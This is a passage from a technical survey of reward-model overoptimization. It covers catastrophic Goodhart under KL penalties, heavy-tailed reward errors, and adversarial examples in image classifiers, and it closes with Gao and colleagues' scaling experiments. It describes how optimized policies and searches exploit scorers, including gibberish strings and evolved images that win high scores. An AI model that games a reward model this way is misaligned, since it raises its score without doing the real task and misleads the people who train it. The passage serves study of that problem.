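Normal distributions are light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, a small divergence keeps its average close to the starting value. Such policies can therefore raise the average score by any amount while gaining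 almost no true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

To prove this, they take the outputs whose error exceeds some large t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c points to the average score, at a cost of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(Z>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm of 1/P(error > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed for a fixed average gain shrinks to zero as t grows. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³. The starting policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs, and a policy that does so once in a hundred gains more than 10 points on average for 0.15 nats. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs, and a policy that produces them once in 100,000 gains just as much for 0.0003 nats, while otherwise behaving like the starting policy. If errors exceeded t with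 probability e^(−t) instead, both changes would require about 10 nats.

For light tails, the result is much more favorable but needs more assumptions. The error must be independent of the true reward, and the true reward must have no upper limit. Then, as β approaches zero, the average true reward of the best policy grows without limit. The reason is that this policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that splits in two:

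$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{Z/\beta}$$

When the true reward V and the error Z are independent, the error doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy gets the same true reward as if it had trained on V itself. The error only wastes some of the divergence. If V and Z have the same normal distribution, half the nats go to raising Z.

Errors with an exactly exponential tail count as light-tailed under the definition, but the penalized reward has no maximum once β is small enough. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for errors whose tails fall faster, such as normally distributed errors.

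Gui and colleagues found that the effect of best-of-n sampling also depends on the tails of the error distribution, assuming independent errors and a true reward with an upper limit. With normal errors, the average true reward keeps rising toward its maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off below the maximum. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, it eventually falls back to the average for a random output, though the fall can begin at a very large n. In simulations with up to 512 draws, the average true reward clearly declined with the heaviest-tailed errors but was still rising with errors from a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom.

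Catastrophic Goodhart isn't limited to KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also considered drawing at random from all outputs above a score threshold. As the threshold rises, the result depends on the error's tail in much the same way. When the error has a much heavier tail than the true reward, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so it is weak evidence about the true reward.

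Some other penalties do rule out the version of the exploit that needs the least KL divergence. Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in score for many heavy-tailed distributions. The result doesn't cover power laws like the 1/t³ example, but order-2 Rényi divergence helps there too. It is 11.5 nats for the first move and 18.4 for the second, so reaching the rarer errors requires more divergence instead of less. For a policy that moves entirely into a pocket, Rényi and KL divergence are both −log p.

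### Correlation among the top scores

A reward model can correlate well with true reward overall and still fail among the outputs that optimization selects. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation within the top-scoring fraction α of outputs as α shrinks. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, in which this correlation goes to zero, from a strong one, in which it turns negative.

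With independent normal errors, the correlation falls extremely slowly. If the errors are a tenth as spread out as the true reward, the correlation stays clearly positive until selection keeps fewer than about one output in 5 × 10²¹. When the true reward has an upper limit and the errors are exponential, the correlation reaches zero at a finite threshold, and further selection neither helps nor hurts.

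Power-law errors can make the correlation between score and true reward negative among high-scoring outputs, because the larger the error needed to reach a threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the probability density of the error falls as x⁻⁴. Errors above a given level then exceed it by half that level on average. To score at least 10, an output with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such outputs that reach the threshold score 15 on average. An output with a true reward of 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that reach the threshold score 14.5 on average. Above the threshold, a higher score therefore tends to indicate a lower true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation can fall to about −1/2 for errors of roughly this kind. As selection tightens further, the average true reward falls back to its value without selection.

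Their rule of thumb from this case is that with an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top half of outputs may already be counterproductive, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule depends heavily on the tails. In one example where the true reward also followed a power law, the harm began only around the top one in four million. A reward model's overall correlation with quality is therefore weak evidence of how much optimization it can withstand.

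True reward can keep rising while the correlation within the selected group goes to zero, so a vanishing correlation isn't always a problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. It occurs with normal distributions, because the selected scores lie so close together that the differences among them carry little information.

### When the error depends on quality

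Most of these guarantees assume that errors are independent of true reward, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this. In one of their examples, the guarantee fails even though the tails are light and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is normally distributed, and the error is noisy where the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. As the score threshold rises, the selected outputs come almost entirely from the noisy region, so their average true reward does not exceed 1 in the limit.

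Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption for two cases. When true reward and error are jointly normal with mean zero, the average true reward among outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Cov}(V,Z)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)+2\operatorname{Cov}(V,Z)}\;m$$

They require the true reward to vary more than the error, which makes the fraction positive, so optimization always helps. Without that condition, optimization can lower the true reward. If the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, and each extra point of score lowers the expected true reward by a quarter of a point. In this example, the reward model's errors are larger than the real differences in quality and tend to raise the scores of bad outputs.

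Their second case pairs an exponentially distributed true reward with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the true reward is small. As the threshold rises, the true reward falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This reverses the usual ordering, but only because they built the example so that a large error implies a small true reward, more strongly when the tail is light. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but the expected true reward still falls without limit because the worst outputs have the heaviest error tails.

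Unequal noise alone can make optimization fail, as in the earlier example of the optimizer's curse. Gui and colleagues simulated normally distributed errors that varied most for the worst outputs, and best-of-n sampling ended up doing worse than random choice. In one simulation where this happened, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Kwa and colleagues also use dependence between error and true reward to explain why true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the error tails looked light when Kwa's team tested open reward models. They suggest that policies with large errors may activate features in the reward model that make outputs worse, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. If they are right, ordinary overoptimization doesn't require catastrophic Goodhart. Too much reward for a feature such as length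 is enough, provided that too much of that feature lowers quality.

### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores given by two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

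Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets past a chat model's safety training. It uses gradients to pick promising token replacements at each position, tests them and repeats. After 1,000 rounds on 133-token strings, the best string scored only 2.24. Its negative log-probability under the chat model was about 1,340 nats, or 10 per token, which makes it extremely improbable. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. They note that selecting ordinary outputs by score raises the average far more for the same divergence.

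The result is good evidence that these models had no enormous, easily reached errors near the chat model's usual output, but it doesn't rule out rarer ones. A sample of 16,000 texts has less than a 2% chance of including any text from a region with one-in-a-million probability. Gui and colleagues proved that no finite sample can guarantee that true reward will keep rising beyond the sample's size. The search may also have been too weak, since the later attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues found high-scoring gibberish for a different reward model. The estimate of how hard an error is to reach covers only one string, and if many similar strings scored as well, the set would be more probable and so easier to reach. Kwa and colleagues also measured scores rather than errors, though they consider it unusual, but possible, for errors to be heavy-tailed when scores are light-tailed.

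A reward model with a limited input length cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because it can score only finitely many texts and so its scores have a maximum. The theorem's unlimited gains are therefore an idealization. Its practical relevance depends on whether scores behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range a policy can reach.

Later work broadly supports the view that ordinary outputs produce light tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues observe that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to raise scores to powers as high as 10 to create heavy tails for their experiments. When they trained a policy under a KL penalty to attack a reward model directly through its input tokens, the scores of the policy's outputs developed a heavier upper tail. However, the theorem concerns the tail under the starting policy, not the attacking policy.

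Pooling prompts may also hide differences between them. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the upper tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that it varied widely. The paper uses "heavy tail" in another sense, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, so its estimates don't show that any prompt meets the condition for catastrophic Goodhart.

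Tests that compare scores with known correct answers measure errors directly instead of inferring them from scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true reward can change as optimization increases: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. One of these reward models improved results up to best-of-2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32, while three others made results worse from the start. These failures appeared with very small samples, which suggests broad misjudgment of code more than rare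 pockets of error. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy also predicted where limiting n would help about as well as the tail measure did.

### Whether training finds the pocket

Most of these theorems describe a policy that is optimal or has a given divergence, but don't show whether a training algorithm would find it. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post about the work by Kwa and colleagues, a reader pointed out that developers could easily catch the extreme outputs during training, because the policy has to sample them first and their high scores would stand out. The reply accepted the criticism, and the post now calls such a policy difficult, not impossible, to tell apart from the starting policy. The remaining worry was about future training methods that are better at optimization or harder to inspect.

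In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, too, the outcome depends on the course of training. Kwa and colleagues think the policy is more likely to increase both its score and its divergence than to stay close to its start and exploit a few enormous errors.

In the invented example, a training run that scored 100,000 summaries from the starting policy would have about a 10% chance of including even one from the pocket. A drift toward wordiness can start with the first batch, because about half the summaries in it are already wordier than average.

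The drift can also change the odds of finding the pocket. If every summary in the pocket has a wordiness of 4, a drift of 3 standard deviations makes these summaries about 1,800 times as likely, so the policy produces one about once in 550 attempts. If they have a wordiness of −1, the same drift makes them about 1,800 times rarer. A policy may therefore find a specific error only because a general bias first shifted its outputs toward that region, and the resulting exploit would have features of both descriptions.

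## What image-classifier research shows about adversarial inputs

The theorems about KL divergence don't determine how much an exploit differs from an ordinary input, but with images, researchers can measure the difference pixel by pixel. Between 2014 and 2019, several groups used image classifiers to study whether adversarial examples lie off the data distribution. Their networks are now old, and classifiers pick labels, whereas reward models rate quality. But a classifier's confidence in a label is also a learned score, so searching for images that raise it resembles training a policy against a reward model.

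### Confident labels for unrecognizable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, built images from scratch instead of altering photographs. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and, for each label, keeps the image that gets the highest confidence. The algorithm needs only the network's output, so it is closer to a policy's trial and error than to an attack that follows gradients. They ran it against a network trained to read handwritten digits on the 60,000 images of the MNIST dataset, and against AlexNet, which was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet.

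On the digit network, fewer than 50 rounds of selection produced images that looked nothing like digits but received at least 99.99% confidence. On AlexNet, the result depended on how the search generated images. Changing pixels independently gave a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 rounds. Evolving small networks that draw regular patterns gave 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. The same kind of pattern generator could draw recognizable objects, and had done so on a website where people picked the pictures they liked, but selecting for AlexNet's confidence mostly produced unrecognizable images.

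The patterns often contained some feature of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated one feature, and deleting some copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. A padded summary might similarly lose reward when someone shortens it. Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is close to extremal Goodhart. A classifier divides all of image space among its classes, so the region it assigns to baseballs can be much larger than the part that real photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get very high confidence while being far from any photograph.

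Separately trained networks shared some of the errors. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, the copies agreed on the label for 64% of the evolved images, although both were at least 99% confident on only 6%. Averaging the confidence of three networks with different designs did not prevent the problem. After 4,000 rounds, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. A reward model ensemble could fail in the same way if its members had learned the same misleading pattern.

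The researchers also tried retraining the networks with the evolved images as an extra class. On digits, the search kept finding new images with 99.99% confidence even after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the website into the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect the generator's style. A reward model retrained on its failures may likewise learn what the exploits look like without learning what is wrong with them.

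### Why a rare error can be close

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to ordinary images, given how often classifiers fail on noisy ones. Take a photograph whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and add to each value a random amount with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of such noisy copies, and that its errors fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary can then cause an error. In any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so for 1% of copies to cross, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away:

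$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = 0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$$

Here Φ⁻¹(0.01) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below 1% of the time. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the typical length of the noise is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$$

The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Almost all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't affect the label, and an attacker who knows the right direction can ignore the others. If an image had only three pixel values, the noise would be about 0.17 long, and the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy copy.

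As the classifier's error rate on noisy copies of the photograph falls, the distance to the nearest error grows only slowly. If the classifier mislabeled one noisy copy in a million, the boundary would be 0.48 away, and at one in a billion it would be 0.60 away. Random testing would almost never reveal such an error, but a change to the photograph too small to see would be enough to cause it.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors that a gradient attack could find. Most of their measurements on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, were close to its predictions. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and the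 attack found one at 0.189. But when the attack could target any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so the formula is only a rough guide to the nearest error of any kind.

For a given error rate μ, a flat boundary also puts the errors as far as possible from the median noisy copy. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that, whatever shape the errors form, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantee requires no assumption about the classifier, but it covers only the noisy copies, not the clean photograph.

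On this account, an adversarial example is the part of a large region of errors closest to the original image. Most of that region is off-distribution, since the classifier learned from clean photographs. Off-distribution search and adversarial examples could then be descriptions of different parts of the same region, and a more accurate reward model would be safer against both kinds of exploit. Ford and colleagues found some support for this in classifiers, where adversarial training reduced errors under noise and training on noisy images gave some protection against small attacks.

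Accuracy on altered inputs is what matters here, and it is hard to achieve. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained with noise reached 99.9% on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on new ones. Training a classifier to resist small changes can also make it less resistant to broad ones. On images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained classifier was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

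### On and off the data manifold

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. Researchers often picture them as a thin surface, or manifold, along which an image can vary in a few natural ways, such as by rotating. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) created a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, slanted, resized and rotated. They attacked a classifier by changing each pixel value by up to 0.3, then found the nearest image on the manifold. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved it off the manifold in a direction nearly at right angles to the surface.

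They explain that a well-trained classifier makes few mistakes anywhere on the manifold, so its training loss barely changes along it. The quickest way to raise the loss is therefore to leave the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues also ran an attack that could change only the generator's settings, such as rotation, and not the letter itself. It found errors too, though less easily. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, these on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, in line with the classifier's falling test error, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Results were broadly similar on handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, although there the researchers had to approximate the manifold with a generative model.

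Later studies also found that most adversarial examples lie off the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found that restricting the attack to the manifold on another controlled task removed 90% of adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images hard to classify. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related pattern in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Adversarial changes push CLIP's internal representations in directions that are rare for clean images.

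Stutz and colleagues' results on training data seem to conflict with Ford and colleagues' link between adversarial examples and ordinary error because the two groups measured different errors. Stutz and colleagues reduced errors on clean images of letters, and training on more of these images gives a classifier little information about what lies off the manifold. Similarly, a reward model may get better at predicting held-out human comparisons without getting better at judging strange text.

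Making a reward model more accurate on ordinary text could still help against a policy trained with a strong KL penalty. Such a policy mostly writes what its starting language model might have written, so its search is more like the attack that changes the generator's settings than the one that changes individual pixels. If the analogy holds, collecting more preference comparisons should protect a reward model better against this policy than against an attacker who can submit any string of tokens.

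### Predictive features that people don't use

An adversarial example can be improbable as a whole and still exploit a pattern that occurs in ordinary data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn useful but non-robust features. Take a task with two classes, and let y be +1 or −1 according to the correct one. A feature f is useful but non-robust if it agrees with the correct label on average, but small changes δ to the images can reverse this agreement:

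$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

To test whether such features exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a random new label and changed the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would output that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled a cat. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labeled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training. The visible content of the training images was almost useless for predicting the new labels, so the classifier must have learned mainly from the small changes. Those changes therefore contained patterns that also appear in normal images of the new label's class.

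In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. The visible content now pointed to the wrong answer, but the classifier was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine-class set.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features an adversarially trained classifier used, then trained a new classifier on them in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of normal images correctly. Under a weak attack, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a classifier trained on the original images. Under an attack twice as strong, the figures were 21.9% and zero. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data and not from the training method.

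Not all adversarial examples exploit such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't. These don't transfer to other networks, and a classifier trained on them doesn't learn to recognize normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of trained weights. Calling the useful features alien may also be an exaggeration. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, at rates well above chance, the labels that classifiers had given to adversarial images.

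A reward model could learn features like these too. Suppose certain phrases are more common in the summaries labelers prefer, but are not why labelers prefer them. A policy could use those phrases more often while staying within the range found in the labeled summaries, and each of its outputs would look ordinary. The exploit would be on-distribution, and a KL penalty would do little to discourage it. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind might only confirm that the phrases predict preference.

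### Long searches against a robust classifier

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst nearby version of it. For a classifier with weights θ and loss L, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where ε limits the size of the change δ. Policies can move much farther than any such limit, so it matters what a classifier trained this way does in a longer search.

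In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a robust ImageNet classifier with ε = 3, then optimized images against it up to a distance of 40, about the length of the noise in the earlier example. Each search started from a blurry random pattern with colors similar to those of the target class and took 60 gradient steps to raise that class's score. The searches produced recognizable animals and objects, even though the classifier was right on only 45% of normal images. An earlier gradient search by Nguyen and colleagues against an ordinary classifier had produced mostly unrecognizable images.

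Protection against small changes therefore helped at more than thirteen times the distance used in training, possibly because a long search consists of short steps. If short steps can raise the score only by adding visible features of the class, those features accumulate. The protection isn't guaranteed at that distance, because adversarial training covers only images close to real photographs, and the search passes through images unlike any of them. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions two explanations from other researchers. In one, adversarial training makes the classifier learn higher-level features. In the other, it keeps the classifier's gradients closer to the image manifold, so the search stays nearer to realistic images. If the second is right, adversarial training works partly by reducing off-distribution search.

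The optimized images still showed a form of overoptimization. Santurkar and colleagues measured them by Inception Score, which is higher when a separate network labels the images confidently. Their images scored 259, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But they did worse on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). The researchers attribute this mismatch to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which probably also work on the network behind the Inception Score.

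Robust training doesn't correct a classifier that has learned the wrong feature. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras. It seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and optimizing a zebra photograph toward "horse" didn't produce a plausible horse.

A reward model for summaries could rely on length the way an image classifier can rely on blue sky. Adding four words can't make a summary much longer, so a reward model trained to ignore small misleading edits could still reward length too much. This adversarial training might stop an appended "What should I do?" from raising the score but still let the policy raise it by padding. The remaining exploits would then look more like extremal Goodhart than adversarial examples.

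### Classifier robustness in 2026

Adversarial training has made classifiers much more robust but hasn't solved the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of normal images correctly, and 75.3% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

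Robustness also reduces accuracy on normal images. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The robust classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark. This loss may be avoidable, since in Stutz and colleagues' experiments with letters, adversarial training matched the accuracy of normal training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

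Ordinary training on much larger datasets hasn't removed the weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested CLIP, a model trained on a massive collection of captioned images that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and followed the gradient until the score reached 0.6, about twice the typical score for a photograph. Zhang, Huo and colleagues' gibberish attack on a text reward model gave the same ordering, with the optimized input scoring above real text.

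Salvatore and colleagues then estimated the number of independent directions in which these high-scoring images vary. For CLIP the number was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of scene. The number was similar when they replaced the description with a meaningless string of letters. Each search began with random noise, so the count partly reflects the noise that remained in the image. Even so, it suggests that points all over image space have high-scoring images nearby, which supports Nguyen and colleagues' explanation and doesn't fit the idea that errors lie in a few rare pockets.

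Across 18 classifiers, the more robust ones had confident regions with fewer dimensions, but even in the most robust, the number of dimensions was far from that of real images. The most robust classifiers produced images that began to look right to people only for the classes whose confident regions had the fewest dimensions.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several current explanations, including off-manifold inputs, non-robust features, the nearly linear behavior of networks and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Several of these could be true at once.

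### From images to text

The noise calculation doesn't apply directly to text, because it requires inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Researchers could replace random words in a summary and count how often the reward model misjudges the result, but no comparable formula would convert that rate into the number of edits needed to reach the nearest error.

Small edits to text can also change the right answer. Researchers who attack image classifiers assume that a tiny change to a picture of a dog leaves it a picture of a dog, but adding "not" to a summary can make it false. A reward model trained to give the same score to all nearby texts would ignore some edits that matter, so adversarial training for text needs a way to check the true quality of each altered version.

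Training pushes a policy toward ever higher scores, not just a changed label. The better comparison is therefore with searches that keep raising a score, like those run by Nguyen, Santurkar, Salvatore and their colleagues. Two of those three groups relied mainly on gradients, which a policy doesn't receive from the reward model.

Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search most resembles a policy in this respect. Against AlexNet, it succeeded mainly when a generator of regular patterns produced its candidates. The exploits a policy finds may likewise depend on what its starting language model tends to write.

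## Experiments that measure overoptimization against a known standard

To judge whether a summary deserves its score, a person has to read the post it summarizes, and tracking the true reward through a whole training run would require a very large number of these judgments. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues avoided most of this work by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. They could then measure how much a smaller reward model overrated the outputs that a policy found. They attributed most of the damage from overoptimization to extremal Goodhart.

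### A reward model in place of labelers

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and labeled the answer that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, which they call proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold model.

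All scores are relative to the starting policy, whose average score is set to zero. This removes constant offsets, which do no harm. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n sampling against it can't steadily lower the true reward.

This design treats the gold model's scores as correct, even when they are mistaken. Human labelers sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a policy can learn to exploit that too. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this source of overoptimization.

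### Two laws and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The gold score R followed one curve under best-of-n sampling and another under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for the two methods. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means that further optimization destroys the gain sooner. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

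$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad\quad \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gold score at the peak is α²/(4β) for best-of-n and β times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. At 60,000 draws, it would have lost a third of its peak gain. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence under the best-of-n law and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement-learning law.

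Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. They checked it by fitting the early part of each run and extrapolating to the rest, and it can't be right near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxies' own scores.

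### Why they blame extremal Goodhart

Gao and colleagues examined which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories of Goodhart effect could make the gold score fall. For regressional Goodhart, they used the noise model discussed earlier for the optimizer's curse, in which each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). They proved that, when gold scores are normally distributed, this relationship holds exactly for normal noise and approximately for noise confined to a narrow range. Such noise can slow the rise in the gold score but can't reverse it, so the fall must come from another kind of noise, such as heavy-tailed noise, or from another kind of Goodhart effect.

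Because the proxies' scores rise roughly in proportion to d, they attributed the gap between that slope and the smaller α to regressional Goodhart. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, using answer length as their example. They expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart. In a causal case, for instance, informative answers tend to be long, so a policy that learns to write longer answers raises its score without improving quality.

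That left adversarial Goodhart, which they take to mean a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They set it aside because they judged their models too weak to do this, and warned that the laws might break down for models that can. This reasoning does not apply to adversarial examples, which don't require a capable agent. Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search used only random changes and selection, and it still found images that fooled AlexNet. None of the four categories covers adversarial examples as such, so ruling out three of them cannot show that adversarial examples were absent.

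Gao and colleagues say only that they expect extremal Goodhart to be primarily responsible. Later writers are often less careful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states as fact that strong optimization pushes a policy into regions that the reward model's training data hardly covered.

### What the measurements say about the choice

As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a gradual improvement in robustness. A larger model may well extrapolate better, but the trend would look much the same if the errors were adversarial examples. In Ford and colleagues' account, a classifier that makes fewer errors on noisy images also has its nearest error farther away, and averaging over many prompts would smooth out sudden jumps. Part of the improvement could also be an artifact, because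 the proxies and the gold model share the GPT-3 design. If a larger proxy shares more of the gold model's mistakes, the experiment will record fewer errors.

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. If finding exploits took skill, the larger policy should have found them sooner, so this is some evidence against the idea that the policy works out the proxy's weaknesses. It is little evidence for or against adversarial examples found by trial and error, because both policies learned from their samples in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply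 be a better model of how people write, which reinforcement learning then reweights by reward.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but its gold score later reached a somewhat higher peak. If a simple version of the off-distribution account were right, the policy that had moved farther would have a lower gold score at a given proxy score, but this was true only early on. However, KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to reward, such as new phrasing that affects neither model's score, so it is a poor measure of how far an output is from the reward model's training data.

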